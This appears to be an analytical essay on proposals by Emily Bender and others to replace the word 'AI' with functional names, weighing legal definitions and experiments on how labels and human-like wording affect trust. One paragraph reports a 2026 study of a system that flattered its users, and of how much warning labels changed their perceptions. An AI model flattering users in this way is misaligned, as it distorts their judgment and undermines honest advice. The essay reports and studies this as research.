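Other replacements pass judgement on the product. One test is whether the name would still fit if the product worked well. "Automatic transcription" would, but "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" wouldn't, because "unverified" is a claim about testing that may be true of one company's agent and false of another's. "Manipulator" accurately describes a product that operates other software, but it also suggests something underhand. Bender and Inie chose the phrase partly for its "suitably gross acronym",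 PUSM, and have asked readers for better ideas. In "synthetic text extruding machine", the first two words describe the output and "extruding" makes fun of it.

"Conversation simulator" is harder to classify. It implies that no real conversation is happening, which Bender believes but not everyone accepts. Still, most people would understand the term at once, and a company could use it without embarrassment.

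McDermott's name G0034 implied nothing about what the program did. A mocking name implies that the program doesn't work, just as UNDERSTAND implied that it did. That is fine on a comedy podcast, but a hospital that wrote "unverified" into its tender documents would be announcing the result of an evaluation before carrying it out. A replacement name can also bring back the anthropomorphic language it was meant to remove. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind", a proposed alternative to "digital twin" for software that imitates a particular person.

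### What happened to Bender's recipe program

Speakers who follow the norm can't count on editors to do the same. In May 2024 Pádraig Belton interviewed Bender for a BBC article on recipes from chatbots. By her account in *Correcting the Record* (Bender, 2024), she explained how chatbots generate text, then described a different kind of program that someone might design specifically for recipes, using a database that recorded each ingredient's type.

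The published article portrayed Bender as conceding that "more sophisticated AI" might help with recipes in future. It then quoted her as saying that one needs a well-defined research question, and inserted "to give the AI" in square brackets. Bender objected that she never talks about giving an AI a research question. She meant the question a scientist or engineer would pursue while building the program.

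The words added in square brackets were meant to clarify what Bender was referring to, but they changed both the person with the question and the kind of software. Bender was talking about a builder designing a recipe program, while the BBC's readers were given a cook typing a request into a smarter chatbot. "Recipe program" would have been just as short as the words that were added. The episode is good evidence for her complaint that "AI" lumps separate systems together, because whoever added the words seems to have thought they made her meaning clearer.

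Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) give milder advice in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. They suggest replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". They still use "chatbot" and "hallucinations", as well as "generative AI tools", which they define as language tools built on LLMs. Davis's *AI needs a new vocabulary*, in the newspaper trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, likewise asks journalists to stop describing AI in human terms, though its headline says that AI "needs" something, a usage Bender and Inie object to.

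### Specific terms and broad statutes

A vague word may mislead newspaper readers, and in a law it can determine which companies have to do anything. Williams and Winters (2025) make this case in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America. Their list of things people call AI includes ChatGPT, résumé scanners, rent-setting software, licence-plate readers, spam filters and the fingerprint reader on an iPhone. They point out that none of that year's "AI bills" regulated all of these. But because the bills share a label, the debate over each one becomes an argument about technological progress in general. For example, a legislator who wants to restrict one pricing algorithm may be told that she is endangering a cure for cancer.

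Williams and Winters want bills that name a technology, a setting or a harm. Their examples include making it a crime to create or share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and requiring developers to test decision software for accuracy and bias before selling it. They would also ban chatbots from conducting therapy. Legislators can debate any of these bills without agreeing on what AI is.

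For a collective term, Williams and Winters recommend "automated systems". The term covers rule-based programs, which "probabilistic automation" excludes, but it is even less specific about how the systems work. Their list also supports Dahlgren's point about overlapping categories, since it puts software that sets individual prices under both "agentic" systems and automated decision systems. The overlap doesn't matter in a blog post, but in a statute, a company could argue that its software belonged in whichever category carried lighter duties.

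Brookings concentrates on verbs. It recommends that statutes use "classify", "score" or "rank" for systems and keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. Like Tucker, it would replace "AI verifies identity" with the names of the companies involved, and it would add the training data and the threshold for a match. Purchasing contracts also benefit from precise wording, since an inspector can test software much more easily against specified image conditions and a permitted error rate than against a claim that it can "see an apple". Brookings expects this to improve results only "at the margin", because it doesn't remove the industry's advantages in information and power.

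Official definitions have been broad. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI described it as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* reports that ALLAI, a Dutch group, objected that this would apply to any software ever written.

Lawmakers have reasons to use broad terms that headline writers don't. A statute has to cover products that nobody has built yet, and a law about "chatbots" would encourage companies to sell the same products as "companions". Rules for the developer of a general-purpose model also have to apply before customers have decided what to do with it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system broadly, partly by whether the software infers its outputs from its inputs. It then bans some practices, places heavy duties on particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has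 separate rules for general-purpose models. A law like this uses the broad term to set which software it could cover and specific terms to set who has to do what, which is most of what Williams and Winters are asking for.

A broad definition is more worrying in a law that takes powers away. Williams and Winters recall that House Republicans pushed for a moratorium on all state regulation of AI. The proposal failed, but with a broad enough definition of AI it would have stopped states from regulating rent-setting software as well as chatbots.

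### Keeping the word and dividing it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share much of Bender's dislike of hype but keep the word "AI". They say our situation with it is roughly that of a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for every form of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their vehicle dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive.

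Those people lack the words "bike" and "truck", and they could add both without giving up "vehicle". But the analogy doesn't cover Bender's other complaint, because "vehicle" doesn't flatter what it names or help sell it by suggesting a mind, as she says "AI" does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer three criteria for whether something counts as AI, which Bender quotes in her encyclopedia article. The first is whether a person would need creative effort or training to do the task. The second is whether the developer specified the system's behaviour directly in code or the behaviour emerged indirectly, such as by learning from examples. The third is whether the system makes decisions "more or less autonomously" and can adapt to its environment.

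The payroll agent meets all three criteria, so they describe what makes it unusual better than a functional name could. Transcription software meets the first two, but it's a stretch to say that it makes decisions. ELIZA fails the second because Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand, yet it is one of the best-known programs in the history of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI is hard to define. The criteria work better as questions to ask a salesperson than as a legal test.

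Ali Alkhatib, whose definition of AI as an ideology Bender adopts, thinks these criteria are the wrong ones. He would look at what a system does to the people subject to it, and he argues that claims of autonomy help to disempower them. He has a point about harm, because a family that loses its benefits is just as badly off whether the cause was a simple formula or a neural network. But whoever has to fix the system needs to know which it was, because a programmer can read a formula and correct it, while a network's errors may show up only in tests.

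The more useful part of Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is separating generative AI, whose progress they call "genuine and remarkable", from predictive AI, which they say often doesn't work at all when used to predict what will happen to individuals. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* lists content moderation as their third main type. To show what is wrong with prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three defendants of the same age, with the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal records. Software that uses only those facts gives all three the same risk score, even though one is deeply remorseful, another is innocent, and the third is eager to finish the crime.

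Employers scoring job applicants and insurers estimating hospital stays face a similar problem. A writer who strictly followed the naming norm would call these products bail scoring, résumé scoring and length-of-stay estimation, and readers might never notice that they share a weakness. Calling them all "predictive AI" makes the connection clear and still distinguishes them from chatbots.

The New Republic objects that sorting AI by whether it works neglects who controls it and for what purpose. That is only partly fair, since Narayanan and Kapoor also condemn some AI that works well, such as face recognition for mass surveillance. But their labels, unlike Bender's questions to Congress, don't prompt anyone to ask who is responsible. The two approaches combine easily, because most of the meaning of "predictive AI" comes from the word "predictive". A headline could say that an insurer stopped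 paying for an 85-year-old's care based on a computer prediction, which would identify the technology, its known weakness and the company without using the word "AI".

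## Does changing the words change beliefs or power?

Bender and Hanna hope that plainer wording will make people harder to fool, and that people who are harder to fool will take some control back from the companies. Experiments can test only the first hope. In some, researchers call the same software "AI" for one group of people and "an algorithm" for another. In others, they describe the software in more or less human terms, and may keep the word "AI" throughout. Researchers can infer little about the effect of one change from experiments on the other.

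### Swapping the label

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues showed each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", and told them nothing else about it. Participants then rated how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, human-like and capable the system seemed.

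The term affected all six ratings. People thought "artificial intelligence" more complex than an "automated system" and more human-like than most of the alternatives. They also thought it more capable than an "algorithm", "machine learning" or a "sophisticated statistical model", but about as capable as a "computer program". The choice of term accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in capability ratings and 14 per cent in human-likeness ratings.

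So the label does make software seem more impressive, as Bender and Hanna say. But Langer and colleagues also asked whether the system would do better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no significant difference to the answers. They suspect that the comparison with a person led participants to read every term as "not a human". Another possibility is that "AI" gives people a vague impression of power, which they set aside when they think about a particular job.

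In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker. In one version, a factory system assigned him a machine part to check. In the other, a call-centre system rated his performance from the content and tone of his calls. Langer and colleagues described the system with one of six terms, or replaced it with a human manager. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they also thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer. A longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the label.

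The task affected trust more than the label did. Average trust in the call-centre software, which judges people, ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, depending on the label. For the factory software, which hands out maintenance jobs, it ranged from 4.60 to 5.28. The label "sophisticated statistical model" produced the most trust in the call-centre software and the least in the factory software.

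In their January 2026 op-ed, Bender and Inie cite the finding about competence as a reason to consider the term "artificial intelligence" especially problematic. They don't mention the finding about trust, which is awkward for them. People can be impressed by a system and, for that reason, not want it listening to their calls. An employer who renamed his "AI" appraisal software a "statistical model" might well have met less suspicion. Of the terms in the experiment, "automated system" is the closest to what the naming norm recommends. People trusted it about as much as "AI" but saw it as less capable and less human-like, which is nearer to what Bender and Hanna want.

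Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, found evidence pointing the other way. They asked 286 people to forecast students' grades over twelve rounds with help from a system's predictions. Half thought the predictions came from an "AI" system and half from an "algorithmic" one, though the predictions were the same. They were nearly perfect in every round except the sixth, when they were off by more than 20 per cent. After that error, people who believed they were using AI rated their trust at 67 out of 100, against 57 for the others. The gap appeared again with stock prices, but not with cryptocurrencies, which people expect to be hard to forecast.

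Candrian and Scherer attribute the gap to participants' belief that an algorithm would repeat its mistake, whereas AI might learn from it. Explaining the error made trust in the "algorithm" recover faster but did not change how fast trust in the "AI" recovered. Candrian and Scherer acknowledge that people may have been responding to the systems' descriptions rather than their labels, because they had also told participants that the algorithmic system followed fixed rules and that the AI system learned from data.

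The two sets of results can both be right. Langer's participants judged a stranger's software before seeing it work, while Candrian and Scherer's had watched theirs perform well. The term "AI" may put people off at first but make those who use the software more forgiving of it. If so, dropping the term would make the software more acceptable to a worker it assesses, but would make an analyst who relies on it less forgiving.

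Langer and colleagues published their results in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, and "AI" now makes many more people think of a chatbot. The newest evidence comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment in which 2,610 people used a system that tended to flatter them. A notice that said only that the system was AI changed none of the measured perceptions. Notices that described the flattery made people think the system less objective, and the most explicit one also lowered their opinion of its responses. None of the notices did much to reduce the influence of the system's advice, and people felt just as understood. This favours the part of the naming norm that calls for describing what the software does, since those descriptions changed perceptions more than the word "AI" did. It also suggests that changing people's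 opinion of a system may do little to change their behaviour.

Labels that tell readers who or what wrote a text raise a separate issue. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that readers in Britain thought a text less accurate if a label attributed it to AI, with limited effects on anything else. Such labels may be useful to readers, but the study didn't test whether "AI" is a good name for the software.

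### Making the description less human

Bender helped run the main experiment on anthropomorphizing language. Inie and colleagues invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two kinds of recommender app or two military drones, and wrote a human-like pitch and a plain one for each product. A restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" in the human-like pitch and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain one. Each of the 954 participants saw the human-like pitch for one product in a pair and the plain pitch for the other, assigned at random. They picked the product they would trust more for their own use, or the one likely to give its users better output, and some answered both questions.

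If human-like wording increases trust, people should choose the product described that way more than half the time, whichever product it is. On personal trust, the human-like descriptions received 2,544 choices (51 per cent) and the plain ones 2,441. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven (p = .14). The split on the question about output was almost the same, 2,529 to 2,439.

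The one apparent exception was personal trust in software presented as a "cognizer", something that knows, remembers or understands. People chose the human-like pitch about 53 per cent of the time, a statistically significant lead. But the whole lead came from the first round, where the cognizer wording described recommenders and personal assistants. In the second round, Inie and colleagues used that wording for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared. The recommenders and assistants now had wording that suggested independent action, and people still leaned towards the human-like versions. People may like human-like descriptions of those kinds of app. With so many comparisons, a few would also look significant by chance.

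This result can't show whether the label "AI" misleads people, because Inie and colleagues didn't test the label. The plain pitch for a sea-patrol drone still included the phrase "AI and ML-powered", and product names such as DermAI Scan didn't change. Each plain pitch removed one kind of human-like wording but could still contain others. Participants also had to choose between two products, so their choices show only which one they preferred. Some wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the lesser evil.

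Following the naming norm can mislead people, as two of the comments show. An email organizer called Cameron was described as "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. One person who chose the plain version wrote that they'd trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI", not realising that it was the kind of thing they distrusted. Another thought a legal program would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the plain version had only renamed them "weighted networks". Inie and colleagues call such misunderstandings a significant risk, and a company with an unpopular product could exploit them.

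In their 2026 op-ed, Bender and Inie nevertheless wrote that anthropomorphizing language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". This claim is much stronger than the 2024 paper's conclusion that such descriptions don't automatically increase trust. They could answer that trust may be misplaced without being high on average, or that years of headlines increase trust even if a pitch of under eighty words doesn't. Either answer may be true, but the experiment doesn't provide evidence for them.

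A more recent study gives them better evidence, though about beliefs rather than trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three videos about LLMs, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated to what extent LLMs had each of forty mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

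The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. People credited LLMs with more thought and emotion, though not with hunger or tiredness, and the effect held up with new participants nine months later. LaCroix and colleagues argue that anthropomorphic language helps produce the misperceptions that hype depends on, and they seem to be right about this kind of message. However, the machine and tool videos didn't lower ratings below those of people who had watched nothing, so plain language may only avoid strengthening a belief that people already hold.

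Trust again followed a different pattern. It was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31. The tool video is close to Bender and Inie's advice to talk about what people use a system to do. If they want people to trust chatbots less, that advice could have the opposite effect.

Chen and colleagues then gave 604 people eight factual questions along with answers from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Some answers contradicted themselves. According to one, divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there was completely banned. People agreed with Theta about three times in four, whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video accepted the contradictory answers less often, 57 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent across all participants. That is the best sign so far that plain talk can change what people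 do. However, these participants had watched several minutes of explanation, which a headline doesn't provide by replacing "AI" with "text generator".

Bender and Inie see language as a way to improve people's understanding of the technology. They cite a 2025 article which found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it and more likely to see it as magical. The article treated this as a reason not to educate the public, because education might reduce adoption. Bender and Inie call that "somewhat absurd", and they are right if the aim is to help people choose well rather than to sell them something.

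But the finding is a correlation, and people who learn how a system works may differ in other ways from people who don't. Viewers of Chen's machine video felt more positive about LLMs, and more confident about using them, than people who had seen no video. A five-minute video can teach only a little, but Bender and Inie can't assume that people who understand the technology will turn against it. They also don't cite any test of whether changing the vocabulary teaches people how the technology works.

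### Critics who want less talk of hype

The linguist Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI* together, think little would improve even if the wording worked and everyone knew exactly what the software could do. They dislike the industry as much as Bender and Hanna do and agree that false claims need rebutting, but they argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that if all the hype disappeared, "hardly any problem would be solved".

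Blix and Glimmer's clearest example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to search social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose views the government dislikes. The software will certainly flag some of the wrong people, and a critic of hype would point out that it doesn't work as advertised. But better software would not make the programme any more acceptable. Blix and Glimmer reply that the errors help if officials want to frighten people into silence, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

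Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. Bender and Hanna treat the claim that AI will replace workers as advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree that it is advertising to investors and employers, but say that workers hear a threat. They argue that an employer can pay a translator or paralegal less once the software is cheap and passable, as mass-produced furniture is, even if it doesn't match a good human's work.

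This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that exposing exaggeration is enough, but it understates the value of accuracy. A threat of replacement works only while workers believe it, so a union that can show that a program fails at half the job can more easily challenge the threat. Some buyers are also fooled, such as a hospital that pays for a scheduling system because it believed the brochure. Blix and Glimmer themselves end by asking for better words. They suggest "automated union busting" and "Techno-Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor's methods for controlling factory work, and admit that they don't know which terms would be most useful. Like Bender and Hanna, they think that names matter, but they would choose names that describe the owners' aims instead of the software's function.

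In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green turn the complaint into a general theory. They define hype as speculative industry stories that make AI look transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They think the usual response, correcting the stories and teaching people about the technology, misidentifies the harm. They call that harm "entrenchment": power and money concentrate in one industry, its products spread through every sector, and the public has no say. They therefore recommend "not literacy, but contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building the collective power to pursue something else.

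Their argument has an advantage over Bender and Hanna's. Opposing the industry because its products don't work gets harder when they start to work, as they did in mathematics this year, but someone who objects to a few companies controlling a powerful technology can accept all those results and object more strongly.

The choice between literacy and contestation is less convincing. One good way to undermine an executive's legitimacy is to show that he said something false, and people need to know enough to recognise the falsehood. Luccioni and LaCroix, who also think confusion about AI serves the companies, propose technical literacy alongside regulation, accountability for institutions and democratic input. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green's account of entrenchment doesn't rule out that combination.

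Ali Alkhatib objects to the naming norm itself. In 2024 he defined AI as a project to centralise power, a definition the blog A Working Library likens to the physicist Ursula Franklin's view of technology as a practice rather than a set of devices. On that view, two systems that use quite different techniques belong together if an agency uses both to take decisions out of people's hands, and separate names hide the similarity. A benefits office could fully follow the naming norm by calling its software "automated eligibility scoring" and still refuse people as before.

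### What Bender and Hanna can reply

Bender and Hanna want more than a change of words. Their book is subtitled "How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want", and they call for regulation, collective bargaining and refusal to use the products. According to a review in *CBR* (2026), on the academic network HASTAC, the last chapter moves from recognising hype and questioning language to governance, then to strategies for resistance. Language is an early step, meant for teachers revising a syllabus and workers whose employers are pressing a new tool on them, among others. These workers have to know what the tool does before deciding whether to refuse it.

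They can also accept Alkhatib's definition, as Bender already does, because the naming norm applies only to products. A campaigner still has to decide in each sentence whether to attack the AI project or describe a particular product.

In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Decca Muldowney (2026), a journalist at DAIR, give a political reason for describing the product, which is that calling it "AI" can gain allies for the industry. They think many people who recognise the harms of AI but defend its responsible use are defending something else, such as the optical character recognition that journalists have long used to turn scanned pages into searchable text. Journalists who think of that tool as "AI" may feel obliged to defend OpenAI too, which they don't have to do if they call it text recognition.

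This is a better argument for the norm's political value than any claim about trust, though nobody has tested it. It works for older and narrower tools, but not for the mathematician whose result came from a general-purpose chatbot. If he names the software, he is still defending the product that Bender and Muldowney want him to give up. They anticipate this objection, replying that people who cite scientific successes usually rely on press coverage that obscures which technology was involved, but the coverage of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture named the model.

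*Research as Resistance (2025)* also lists renaming as a way for researchers to disrupt hype, and adds that accurate names make a technology's successes easier to discuss as well as its flaws. But people who organise against these products often find the broad name more useful. In *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action*, Zheng, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition of librarians, lecturers, other staff and students at the University of Michigan, whose members include Chowdhary and Zhang. The coalition began in autumn 2024, amid budget cuts and the threat that AI would replace workers, and has held a public workshop to question whether AI at the university is inevitable. Its members call their project "AI resistance". A librarian and a graduate teacher may face quite different software, but the broad term helps them see that they have the same quarrel with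 management.

Langer and colleagues suggest that a plainer term might weaken such campaigns. They think the public may protest more if journalists write that employers are using "artificial intelligence" to judge applicants than if they write "algorithms". They also wonder whether the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted as much attention as guidelines for trustworthy computer programs. This is speculation, but it fits their finding that people trusted "AI" less to evaluate a worker. A union at Chris's call centre might do best to use "AI" on its meeting poster and "software that scores employees' calls" in the clause it wants management to sign.
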